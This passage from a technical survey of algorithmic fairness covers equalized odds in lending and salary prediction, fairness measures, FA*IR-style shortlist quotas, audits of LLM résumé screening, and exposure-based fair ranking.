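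Both corrections achieve parity in acceptance rates, so the choice between them doesn't affect Calib's main fairness result, but it does affect whose scores change and by how much. Moving only the minority's scores leaves most scores alone, and a threshold tuned on majority pairs keeps its meaning. The barycenter spreads the adjustment across groups, which matters if large changes to a score do more damage than several small ones. Moslemi earlier acknowledged that the barycenter doesn't guarantee the smallest change to the scores.

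### How matching differs from regression and ranking

Moslemi and Milani argue that matching differs from regression because matching scores have fixed limits and often crowd near them, and because people use both the score and the decision it produces. Errors in that decision matter, so fairness criteria based on true labels are a natural choice. Most work on fair regression and ranking instead uses criteria that ignore the true outcome. They consider the dependence on true labels the main technical difference.

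That difference comes more from common practice than from the definitions, since equalized odds also applies to predicted quantities. The more important difference for C-Calib is that a matching case has only two possible true labels, and the right one can usually be guessed from the score. A predicted salary has neither property, so the method doesn't transfer back to regression without another way to divide people into comparable groups.

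Ranking methods usually aim for proportional representation near the top of a list. Moslemi and Milani aim for similar scores at every threshold, partly because nobody knows in advance how many pairs are true matches. They also mention showing a user the best candidates for one record. If that record belongs to the minority, their definition makes every candidate pair a minority pair. Both Calib and C-Calib keep the order of scores within a group, so the order of the candidates stays the same, apart from ties and rounding. If the record belongs to the majority, the candidates can form both minority and majority pairs, and their order can change. If women are the minority, the correction can therefore alter the results of a search for a man's duplicate records but not a woman's.

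These corrections also can't help pairs that the matcher never scores. Comparing every record with every other takes a lot of computation, so most systems first run a step called blocking, which discards pairs that look unlikely to match. If blocking discards 10% of the minority's true matches and 2% of the majority's, even a perfect matcher can't recover them. Moslemi, in *Fairness in Entity Matching and Blocking*, found clear disparities in common blocking methods on standard benchmarks, and these disparities grew in the final matches.

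## Equal error rates: from yes-or-no labels to continuous outcomes

C-Calib has to estimate which pairs of records match, but a lender with repayment records knows the true labels and can compare the groups' error rates directly. Hardt and colleagues did this for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They counted a borrower as a defaulter if the borrower left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days during the next 18 to 24 months.

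### Why equalized odds may need a coin flip

A *ROC curve* shows how a score's true positive rate and false positive rate change together as the threshold moves. For a lender, these are the shares of repayers and of defaulters that it accepts. Each group has its own curve. Suppose three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Group A: repayers, defaulters accepted | Group B: repayers, defaulters accepted |
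|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30%, 0% | 30%, 10% |
| 0.6 | 80%, 20% | 60%, 20% |
| 0.4 | 90%, 40% | 80%, 40% |

The score separates repayers from defaulters better in A. Thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B still achieve equal opportunity, because they accept 80% of repayers in both groups. But they also accept 40% of B's defaulters and only 20% of A's. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, so both groups have to be at the same point on the graph. A's curve is above B's everywhere except at the ends, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody, so no useful pair of thresholds achieves equalized odds.

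The lender can instead use a random rule for A, accepting everyone who scores at least 0.8, refusing everyone below 0.4 and flipping a coin for the rest. This accepts 60% of A's repayers and 20% of its defaulters, the same shares that a threshold of 0.6 accepts in B. Hardt and colleagues showed that a random choice between two thresholds in each group is always enough to achieve equalized odds. At each false positive rate, the best true positive rate available under equalized odds is that of the group with the lowest ROC curve.

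*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) points out that an applicant who loses the coin flip could keep asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. If everyone did this, A's threshold would in effect be 0.4, and the bank would accept 90% of A's repayers and 40% of A's defaulters.

### The cost in the credit data

Hardt and colleagues modelled a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to the common cut-off of 620. They compared each rule's profit with the most the lender could earn by choosing a separate threshold for each group with no fairness constraint:

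| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equalized odds reduced the lender's profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity did. This was because the scores were most accurate for white borrowers, and equalized odds stops the lender from benefiting from that extra accuracy. Hardt and colleagues think this gives the lender a useful incentive to predict repayment better in the other groups, since doing so can recover the lost profit.

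The percentages show how the rules differ, but they aren't estimates of what a real lender would lose. A score of 620 implied an 18% chance of default on at least one account, but only about a 2% chance on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the higher figure because it makes the contrast between the two criteria clearer.

### Correcting the whole score

A score satisfies equalized odds at every common threshold only if each threshold gives all groups the same true and false positive rates. The groups' ROC curves must therefore be identical, and each point on the curve must correspond to the same threshold in every group.

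Sometimes the two groups' ROC curves have the same shape and only the thresholds differ. If B reaches every point at a threshold 0.1 lower than A does, adding 0.1 to B's scores equalizes the error rates at every threshold, and neither group loses accuracy. If the shapes differ, shifting or rescaling the scores can't help, because a ROC curve depends only on the order of scores within the group. Post-processing adds no information about B, so it can't raise B's curve except by smoothing out dents. If A's curve is higher, post-processing has to add randomness to A's scores until they are no more accurate than B's. If the curves cross, each group loses accuracy in the range where its own curve was higher. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend correcting a score only when the lender can't get better features or more data.

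Even a simple shift can be hard to interpret. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that no test of error rates can tell apart, because both produce exactly the same scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language people speak at home, which strongly indicates their group, and the shift removes that influence. In the other, the score measures wealth, which fully explains the groups' different repayment rates, and the shift adds an adjustment for group.

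### When the outcome is a salary

When the outcome is a salary, equalized odds compares the groups' distributions of predictions at every true salary. Suppose an employer has records of 10,000 people, a tenth of them in group 1, with salaries spread evenly from 20,000 to 120,000. A band 1,000 wide contains about ten people from group 1, too few to estimate a distribution. Wider bands mix people with different salaries. If group 1 averages 43,000 in the band from 40,000 to 50,000 and group 2 averages 47,000, a perfect predictor's average predictions will differ by 4,000 between the groups.

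More data would solve that problem, but a harder one remains. Suppose experience determines each person's expected salary, and actual salaries vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 (in thousands). Expected salaries average 50 in group 1 and 60 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Both the expected salaries in each group and the variation around them are normally distributed. The most accurate prediction is the expected salary, which is the same for people with the same experience.

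This prediction violates equalized odds. Among people who earn 55, the average prediction is 52.5 in group 1 and 57.5 in group 2, because a salary of 55 more often reflects good luck in group 1 and bad luck in group 2. The difference is 5 at every actual salary, so adding 2.5 to predictions in group 1 and subtracting 2.5 in group 2 removes it. This raises mean squared error only from 100 to about 106, but people with the same experience now get predictions 5 apart.

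A shift is no longer enough if the standard deviation of expected salaries in group 2 is 20. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) gives a formula for this case. An expected salary of $x$ becomes $2x-50$ in group 1 and $1.25x-15$ in group 2, plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 8.7 in group 2 only. For example, an expected salary of 55 becomes 60 in group 1 and, before the noise, 53.75 in group 2. Mean squared error doubles to 200. Moving everyone's prediction towards the overall average by the same rule preserves equalized odds and, if the groups are equally large, reduces the error to about 130.

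Baer and colleagues use this result to argue against equalized odds. A main argument for equalized odds is that a perfect predictor always satisfies it, but they think this argument is weaker in regression. In the salary example, perfect prediction is impossible, and the best available predictor violates equalized odds even though it ignores group. The same problem occurs in classification, where an accurate but imperfect repayment score usually violates equalized odds for the same reason when the groups repay at different rates.

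### Noise that isn't normal

The shift worked because changing group moved the distribution of predictions at each actual salary without changing its shape. Tang and Zhang proved that this depends on the normal distribution. In their model, $A$ is the protected characteristic, $X$ is a feature, $H$ is a hidden factor and $Y$ is the outcome:

$$X=qA+E_X,\qquad H=bA+E_H,\qquad Y=cX+dH+E_Y.$$

The $E$ terms are independent noise. Suppose the feature influences the outcome, the outcome depends on the characteristic, and the noise has smooth densities that are positive everywhere. Even with unlimited data, a linear prediction $\alpha A+\beta X$ that uses the feature can satisfy equalized odds only if both $E_X$ and the outcome's combined noise, $dE_H+E_Y$, are normal.

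The proof treats the characteristic as continuous, like a minority's share of a district's population. With only two groups, some specially constructed non-normal noise also allows exact equality, but ordinary data are unlikely to have such noise.

For any predictor $f$ without randomness, linear or not, equalized odds holds exactly when

$$\int \delta\big(v-f(a,x)\big)\,p(x\mid a,y)\,dx$$

is the same in every group $a$, for every true outcome $y$ and prediction $v$. The delta function $\delta$ picks out the features that lead to prediction $v$, so those features must be equally common in every group among people with the same true outcome. This is just the definition of equalized odds written out for such a predictor, so it doesn't rule them all out. If the features depend on group only through the outcome, any prediction from those features alone satisfies it. In most other cases it would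 take a coincidence.

### What randomness can do

Tang and Zhang present a theorem that random predictors can satisfy equalized odds under mild assumptions when the features and outcome are continuous. They tested this by giving a neural network random noise as an extra input and penalizing it for violating equalized odds. On simulated data with two kinds of non-normal noise, a statistical test found no violation in 8 of 10 runs for one kind and 9 of 10 for the other. Without the random input, this fell to 1 and 0 runs.

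Finding no violation doesn't prove there is none, and the good results held only when the test set wasn't too large compared with the training set. The fairness penalty also made predictions much less accurate. Mean squared error was about 0.06 with or without the random input, compared with 0.003 to 0.004 without the penalty.

The theorem guarantees only that the prediction will depend on the features or the group, not that it will carry any information about the outcome. The last step of the proof rescales the predictor separately for each combination of group and features, which can upset the balance between groups, so the proof does not establish the general result.

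An example with categories shows what can go wrong. Suppose the only feature is whether someone has a degree:

| True salary | Group A with a degree | Group B with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% |
| Middle | 50% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 80% |

Suppose a random predictor predicts "high" with one probability for people with a degree and another for people without. The groups match at low and high salaries only if both probabilities are the same in A as in B. They then match at middle salaries only if a degree makes no difference to the probability. The same applies to every other predicted value, so any predictor that satisfies equalized odds is useless. If nobody had a middle salary, predicting directly from the degree would satisfy equalized odds without any correction.

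When the outcome is yes or no, a predictor without randomness may also be unable to equalize error rates unless it accepts everyone or nobody. This happens in one of Tang and Zhang's examples, where a single feature is present in 60% of yes cases and 40% of no cases in one group, and in 20% and 70% in the other. On simulated data with this pattern, the largest gap between the groups' error rates was 0.03 for a classifier that used randomness and 0.34 for one that didn't. Both were right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

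If A's scores in the lending example are spread evenly between neighbouring thresholds, the lender could replace the coin flip with a fixed rule that accepts everyone in A who scores from 0.5 to 0.7 or at least 0.8. This rule also accepts 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, although it refuses someone at 0.75 and accepts someone at 0.55. A band like this always exists when scores are continuous, because it has to match only two rates. For salaries, a fixed rule would have to match a rate at every true salary, which is generally impossible.

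### Measuring violations without a table of errors

To check salary predictions, Steinberg and colleagues train one classifier to guess a person's group from their true salary, and another to guess it from both the true and the predicted salary. Under equalized odds, knowing the predicted salary doesn't help. Their measure is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\rho(y_i,s_i)}{1-\rho(y_i,s_i)}\cdot\frac{1-\rho(y_i)}{\rho(y_i)},$$

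where $y_i$ is the true salary, $s_i$ is the predicted salary and $\rho$ is the estimated probability of belonging to group 1. Each term compares the odds of group membership with and without the prediction, and a value of 1 means no violation. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one person can dominate the average. They also propose a version based on mutual information, which uses logarithms and is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

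Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, compared the density-ratio measure with another measure of equalized odds. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets and checked whether the two measures ranked the models similarly. Their follow-up, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, kept the density-ratio formula but changed the classifier that guesses the group. These are the rank correlations:

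| Comparison | Law school grades | Crime rates | Insurance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio and the other measure | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.17 |
| Logistic regression and a Gaussian kernel classifier | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Logistic regression and a polynomial kernel classifier | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The ordinary correlations between the two measures were 0.83, 0.50 and −0.31. None of the negative correlations is statistically significant, so the methods show no reliable agreement on the insurance data. A researcher could make a correction look successful or unsuccessful by choosing a different classifier for the audit.

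Measures of demographic parity can also disagree, even though they don't condition on the true outcome. Two that compare distributions directly had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with each other, which is unsurprising for such similar measures. But on the insurance data, their correlations with a density-ratio measure of parity were only 0.42 and 0.44.

Almajed and colleagues trace part of the problem to probabilities close to 1. If the estimated probability of belonging to a group rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the odds rise from 999 to 9,999. On the crime data, the classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999. One model's parity measure fell from 79.78 to 8.19 when the researchers capped probabilities at 0.99, and to 0.94 when they capped them at 0.9. Because the audit uses a classifier, scores crowded near 1 cause problems in regression too.

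### Choosing how much inequality to allow

Making error rates exactly equal can be impossible or can make predictions less informative, so Xu studied the best trade-off between violations of equalized odds and the information a prediction carries about the true outcome. Xu proved that, for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes, choosing at random between at most two deterministic predictors can reach any point on this trade-off or come as close to it as we like. It follows that reducing the violation by the same amount again loses at least as much information as the previous reduction.

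This randomness differs from the lender's coin flip because Xu assumes the user knows which predictor the coin selected. The overall violation is then a weighted average of the two predictors' violations, so it can be zero only if both are zero. The lender's coin flip equalizes acceptance rates for repayers only if the result stays hidden. Anyone who knew which threshold A's applicants faced would see the lender accept either 30% or 90% of A's repayers, compared with 60% of B's.

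Xu's training penalty is less general than the theorem. It estimates the violation by counting combinations of group and true outcome, so it works only when both take a limited number of values. Applying it to a continuous outcome such as salary would require an additional model of the distributions.

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) set the error rates directly. Their method finds the most accurate combination of true and false positive rates that each group's ROC curve allows within the fairness limits, then randomizes decisions to produce those rates. They limited the gaps between groups in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision (the share of yes decisions that are correct) to 0.05. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data and from 79% to 69% on income data with five groups.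 All the average gaps met the limit except the precision gap, which was 0.07.

Most of that loss of accuracy seems to come from combining precision with the other limits. An existing method that targeted only equalized odds kept accuracy at 67% and 78%, although it left gaps in true positive rates of 0.09 and 0.06. Jiang and Dobriban also report that their method changed only 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income data. The 3% can't be the share of the original model's decisions that changed, because a ten-point fall in accuracy requires at least 10% of decisions to change. It appears to include only the random changes made after the method had moved the thresholds.

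The method uses two numbers to describe each group's error rates. With ten salary bands and ten possible predictions, each group would have 90 numbers to control, and no simple curve would show which combinations are possible.

### Do true labels set classification apart?

Regression can use true outcomes as much as matching does, although Moslemi and Milani contrast the two. Hardt and colleagues' original definition of equalized odds covered continuous outcomes, and Tang and Zhang trained regression models to satisfy it. Ranking can use true outcomes too, for example by comparing pairs of people whose correct order is known.

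Yes-or-no labels have a practical advantage, since each group has only two error rates to equalize. An employer predicting salaries could get the same advantage by asking only whether someone earns at least 50,000 and equalizing the error rates for that question. But if two people both earn 90,000, the model could then predict 60,000 for the one in group 1 and 90,000 for the one in group 2, and neither prediction would count as an error.

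## Top-k shortlists: minimum shares and their link to thresholds

An employer with ten interview slots needs to choose ten applicants, not accurately predict every applicant's salary. Fairness rules for shortlists often set a minimum share for a protected group. The minimum may be a voluntary commitment or a legal requirement. Spain, for example, requires at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts to be women.

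*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) describes a rule that counts each group's members only among the first $k$ places. If the minimum is three of the first ten places, all three protected candidates can be in places 8 to 10, which doesn't help them if the recruiter stops reading after five. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, therefore set a minimum for the first place, the first two, the first three and so on.

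### The test behind the minimums

FA\*IR compares the list with a series of coin tosses, in which each place goes to a protected candidate with probability $p$, the target share. If the first $i$ places contain $x$ protected candidates, they pass when

$$F(x;i,p)>\alpha,$$

where $F(x;i,p)$ is the chance of getting $x$ or fewer protected candidates in $i$ tosses, and $\alpha$ is the significance level.

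With a target share of 0.5 and a significance level of 0.1, the top three may contain no protected candidates, because the chance of getting none in three tosses is 0.125, which is above 0.1. The top four must contain at least one, because the chance of getting none in four tosses is 0.0625, which is below 0.1. Repeating this test for positions 1 to 10 gives minimums of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

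Zehlike and colleagues applied the test to searches on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. With a target of 0.4, the test requires at least one protected candidate in the first five places and at least two in the first nine. In a search for copywriters, the only woman in the top ten was in seventh place, so the ranking failed at position 5. In a search for economists, a woman was first and the next nine were men, so the ranking failed at position 9. In a search for market research analysts, where men were the minority, men were in second and eighth place, so the ranking passed.

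A list of ten is tested ten times, so even a fair process has ten chances to fail. With a target of 0.5, lists filled by coin tosses miss at least one minimum 12.9% of the time, not 10%, and this rate rises with the length of the list. To keep the overall rate at 10%, each test has to use a stricter significance level, which is 0.0313 for a list of 40 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000.

Short lists may have no table of minimums whose failure rate exactly matches the chosen level, because the minimums are whole numbers. With ten places, lowering the minimum at position 9 from 3 to 2 reduces the failure rate to 11.1%, and the next possible table reduces it to 7.5%. The original search for a corrected level failed on very short lists with low targets. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, replaced it with a search that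 picks the table whose failure rate is closest to the chosen level, which in this example is the 11.1% table.

### Merging two queues

FA\*IR builds the list from two queues, one of protected candidates and one of everyone else, each sorted by score. If filling the next place with an unprotected candidate would break the minimum, the place goes to the first person in the protected queue. Otherwise it goes to the higher scorer of the two people at the front. If every unprotected candidate outscores every protected one, the uncorrected minimums put protected candidates in places 4, 7 and 9.

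FA\*IR never ranks anyone ahead of a higher-scoring member of their own group. Among lists that respect this order and meet the minimums, it gives the smallest possible gap between the highest-scoring person left out and the lowest-scoring person included.

Zehlike and colleagues compared it with an earlier method by Feldman and colleagues, which aligns the groups' score distributions by giving each protected candidate the score of the unprotected candidate at the same rank within their own group. In the table, the ordering gap is the largest amount by which someone on the list outscores a person placed above them. The selection gap is the largest amount by which someone left off the list outscores a person on it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

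| Protected group and list | Share by score alone | Share with FA\*IR, alignment | Ordering gap | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans, COMPAS, top 1,000 | 25% | 46%, 51% | 0.203, 0.228 | 0.109, 0.130 |
| Under 25, German credit, top 100 | 9% | 15%, 15% | 0.044, 0.166 | 0.046, 0.046 |
| Under 35, German credit, top 100 | 24% | 50%, 55% | 0.114, 0.212 | 0.059, 0.063 |
| Women, SAT scores, top 1,500 | 49% | 57%, 56% | 0.017, 0.017 | 0.008, 0.004 |

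The target for African Americans was 50%, but the list contains 46%, because the corrected test accepts about 463 protected candidates in 1,000. FA\*IR's smaller gaps in that row and for people under 35 may be partly because it moved fewer people. The row for people under 25 is a better comparison, because both methods reached 15%. Both take the best-scoring members of each group, so they selected the same hundred people, but FA\*IR ranked them much closer to the order of their scores.

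On the SAT data, alignment left a smaller selection gap than FA\*IR. The methods also differ in how they treat a group that already has an advantage. Women made up 19% of the COMPAS data but 28% of the top 1,000 by score. FA\*IR left their share at 28% because it only sets a minimum, while alignment cut it to 19%.

### When the pool is small

A coin-toss model leaves out how each pick changes the mix of candidates left. If a pool has ten protected candidates and ten others, and the first four places go to unprotected candidates, ten of the remaining 16 are protected. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by comparing the list with a random shuffle of the actual pool. The test rejects a list if the chance of a shuffle giving that few protected candidates or fewer is $\alpha$ or less.

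There are 184,756 ways to choose ten people from these 20. Counting those with zero, one, two or three protected candidates gives

$$\frac{1+100+2025+14400}{184756}\approx 0.089.$$

This probability is below 0.1, so three protected candidates are too few and the minimum at position 10 is four. If a fair coin toss decided each position instead, the chance of three or fewer protected candidates would be 0.172, which is above 0.1, so three would be enough.

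But the minimum of four applies only before correcting for repeated tests. Counting all possible orders of this pool gives the exact correction:

| Minimum at position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Fair lists that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, uncorrected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12.9% |
| Coin tosses, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11.1% |
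| Finite pool, uncorrected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15.5% |
| Finite pool, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9.9% |

After correction, both methods require three in the top ten, and the finite-pool test is stricter only at positions 6 and 9. For larger pools, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues estimate the correction from about a million random shuffles.

The finite-pool test also covers the bottom of the list, because too many protected candidates near the top means too few further down. In one ranking of university students by grades, all the women appeared in roughly the top 70%, leaving only men below. The finite-pool test flagged this ranking as unfair, but the coin-toss test didn't.

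If the target differs from the protected group's share of the pool, hyperFA\*IR gives protected candidates extra weight in the draw. For a target of 50% in a pool that is 30% protected, each protected candidate is 2.33 times as likely to be drawn as an unprotected one. The first place then has a 50% chance of going to a protected candidate, and the protected share falls towards 30% further down the ranking. If the chance stayed at 50% for every place, a pool of 100 would run out of its 30 protected candidates by around place 60.

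### A quota is a pair of thresholds

*Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) defines a quota policy as a separate threshold for each group. Among the ten applicants from the start of this report, a quota of two places per group selects those with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 in A and those with 0.92 and 0.55 in B. Thresholds of 0.90 for A and 0.55 for B select the same four people, as does a single threshold of 0.90 after adding 0.35 to every score in B.

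Unlike a lender's thresholds, these depend on who else applies. If someone in B with a score of 0.70 joins the pool, B's threshold rises to 0.70 and the applicant with 0.55 loses their place. Thresholds fixed in advance would accept all three and meet the quota only on average.

The disadvantaged group doesn't always get the lower threshold. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies two groups, one with noisier scores than the other. A shortlist chosen by score alone takes more people from the group with the more spread-out scores, so equal selection rates require a higher threshold for that group.

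### Parity on average and parity in each list

If the groups' scores have the same distribution and each applicant's score is independent of the others', a person's group is unrelated to their place in the list. When the applicants are drawn at random from a large population, every place has the same chance of going to a member of a given group, independently of the other places. This is the hypothesis that FA\*IR tests. When the pool is fixed, every ordering of the applicants is equally likely, which is the hypothesis that hyperFA\*IR tests.

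Demographic parity for scores therefore gives proportional shortlists on average, but not every time. In the pool of 20, the average top ten has five protected candidates, but only 34% of shuffles have exactly five, and 9% have three or fewer. Aligning the two groups' scores within the current pool gives much steadier results than a correction fitted to earlier applicants, because it matches the groups rank by rank. That is why alignment in the experiments produced shares so close to each group's share of the data.

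Passing FA\*IR's test is weak evidence that a process is fair. If each place goes to a protected candidate with probability 0.4 when it should be 0.5, a test at position 10 detects the problem in only 17% of lists, those with two or fewer protected candidates in the top ten.

Repeated use makes this worse. When protected candidates always score lowest, FA\*IR puts three of them in every list of ten, and every list passes its test. Ten searches then select 30 protected candidates out of 100, but 100 fair coin tosses would give 30 or fewer heads only about 0.004% of the time. An organisation that runs many searches should therefore test the combined total as well.

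### What a quota does with the scores

A fixed quota uses only the order of scores within each group, so clustering of scores near 0 and 1 matters only if the last place on the shortlist falls inside a cluster. FA\*IR also compares scores across groups when the list already meets the minimum. With the perfect classifier from earlier, a shortlist of ten from each group includes all ten of A's yes cases but only ten of B's 20. Those 20 have tied scores, so chance decides which ten are chosen. If the scores were nearly tied, noise could decide instead.

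Tie-breaking between people from different groups can also determine whether a list meets its quota. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, counts a scoring formula as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets every quota. With many overlapping groups, even checking whether such a tie-break exists can take an impractical amount of computation.

A quota also leaves the scores uncorrected. This helps a lender that needs calibrated scores for pricing. But an employer who invites four people under a quota and then hires the highest scorer will hire the same person as without the quota.

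### Testing a ranking from a language model

Everything so far takes the order within each group as given, which is risky when a language model ranks the résumés. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models don't consistently pick the better-qualified candidate and that they select demographic groups at different rates. A quota can correct the rates, but it still selects whoever the model ranks highest in each group.

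Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe an audit that changes a candidate's identity and keeps the qualifications fixed:

1. A language model writes résumés that reveal nothing about identity, some suited to the job and some not.
2. It then writes nine further versions of each, with different combinations of sex, name origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability.
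3. A language model extracts the skills and experience from each résumé, and a smaller model scores how closely they match the job description.
4. The audit ranks the candidates separately for each version and compares each person's score and place with their baseline.

The example had five jobs with 100 candidates each. Average scores rose by 0.001 to 0.007, within the tolerance of 0.02. Candidates moved by 4.3 to 5.3 places on average, and 84% to 92% of each baseline top ten stayed in the top ten. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. The audit labelled this result low risk.

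The evidence is weaker than that label implies, because seven of the passes compare the baseline with itself. There was also no version that reworded a résumé without changing the person's identity, so some of the movement may come from wording alone.

A bigger problem for shortlists is that the audit ranks each version only against itself. If the model took 0.01 off the score of every older woman, their order among themselves wouldn't change, and the model would pass on all nine metrics. But in a real applicant pool where neighbouring scores are 0.001 apart, each of these women would fall about ten places. The audit should rank different versions together, as happens in practice.

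*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses a simpler design that can detect a uniform penalty. In each of its 24,024 pairs, a Black and a White candidate apply for the same real job and differ only in name, so any consistent difference in their scores is due to the name.

### The case against quotas

The most common objection to quotas is that they pass over better candidates. With two places for each group, the applicant in A with 0.60 loses a place to the applicant in B with 0.55. That is a real loss if the scores are accurate, but scores can understate a group's ability. Mathioudakis and colleagues cite a study of nearly 25,000 American law students in which students of colour had much lower admission test results, but the difference between groups in the chance of passing the bar exam didn't justify the large gap in admission rates.

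Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, work out when reserving a place improves a shortlist. They study the Rooney Rule, a requirement the National Football League adopted in 2002 that at least one finalist come from an underrepresented group. In their model, both groups have the same distribution of potential, but the committee divides its estimate for each minority applicant by a bias factor. The rule changes the shortlist only when the committee would have chosen no minority finalists, in which case the best minority applicant replaces the lowest-ranked finalist.

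Suppose there are two finalists and a large pool, and the chance that someone's potential exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. According to their formula, the rule raises the finalists' expected potential if the bias factor is above about 1.85 when the groups are equally large, or above about 2.9 when there are half as many minority applicants. With a quarter as many or fewer, the rule doesn't help however biased the committee is, because the best person in a group a quarter the size is, on average, only as good as the second-best person in the larger group.

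One place out of two is a lot to reserve for a fifth of the applicants, but on longer lists the minimum can be closer to the group's share. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) reports that, under the same model of bias and with one affected group, some minimum always brings the selected candidates' true quality close to the best possible. This works because dividing every score in a group by the same factor doesn't change the order within that group, and a quota depends only on that order. It wouldn't work if the bias affected some members more than others, or if the groups' potential really differed.

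Another objection is that quotas hold people to different standards. Cai warns that this creates legal risk, citing the American case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, and proposes changing the scoring formula for everyone instead. In Cai's example, a college that weights grades and test scores equally admits too few women and Black students, but meets both targets with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

The college then scores everyone with the same formula, although it still chose that formula to reach targets for particular groups. Changing the weights can also reorder people within a group, which a quota never does. An applicant with 0.70 for grades and 0.95 for the test beats one with 0.85 and 0.78 under equal weights, but loses under the new weights. That is reasonable if grades predict success better than the test does, but the college can't conclude that from the targets alone.

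Cartier van Dissel and colleagues list further criticisms of affirmative action, including stigma and the risk that the most privileged members of a protected group take most of the places. Separate quotas can also miss people who belong to two groups. A shortlist of two white women and two Black men meets a quota of two women and two Black candidates but includes no Black women. A separate minimum for Black women would fix this, but a list of four has room for only a few such minimums.

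## Attention by position: why one score per item is not enough

A quota determines who gets onto a shortlist. Two lists with the same members can still treat a group very differently, because users are more likely to inspect higher positions, as *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) notes.

### Exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measure an item's exposure by the share of users who examine its position. A platform can estimate these shares by tracking users' eyes or by swapping results and seeing how clicks change. Researchers without such data usually assume that position $j$ has a discount of

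$$v_j=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)},$$

which gives 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356 for the first six positions.

In their main example, an employer searches for software engineers and finds three men with relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of employers making this search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places, with an average exposure of 0.710, and the women in the bottom three, with 0.391. The women get 45% less exposure because of a difference of 0.03 in average relevance. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, but the discount they state gives 45%, which also fits the disparity ratio they report.)

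The simplest remedy is to require equal average exposure for the two groups, which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes as the counterpart of demographic parity in classification. No single order of these six people makes the averages equal. The closest order puts one group in first, fifth and sixth place, which gives that group an average exposure of 0.581 and the other 0.521.

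### A lottery over rankings

Singh and Joachims therefore choose the ranking at random and require equal exposure only on average. Six people have 720 possible orders, and the number grows explosively with longer lists. But exposure and usefulness to the employer depend only on $P_{ij}$, the probability that person $i$ is in position $j$, so 36 numbers are enough. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s relevance, the task is to

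$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,u_i\,v_j,$$

subject to three conditions: each person's probabilities add up to 1, each position's probabilities add up to 1, and the groups' average exposures are equal. The objective and the conditions are all linear in $P_{ij}$, so standard linear programming finds the best solution.

The solution is a table of probabilities, but the employer needs a single list. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition turns any such table into a lottery over at most $(n-1)^2+1$ rankings of $n$ items. In the example, two rankings are enough. Singh and Joachims suggest basing the draw on the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

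Equal exposure lowered the usefulness of the ranking by only 0.4% because the applicants had such similar relevances. But the constraint does not depend on relevance. If the men had relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women had 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same lottery and lower the ranking's usefulness by about 21%.

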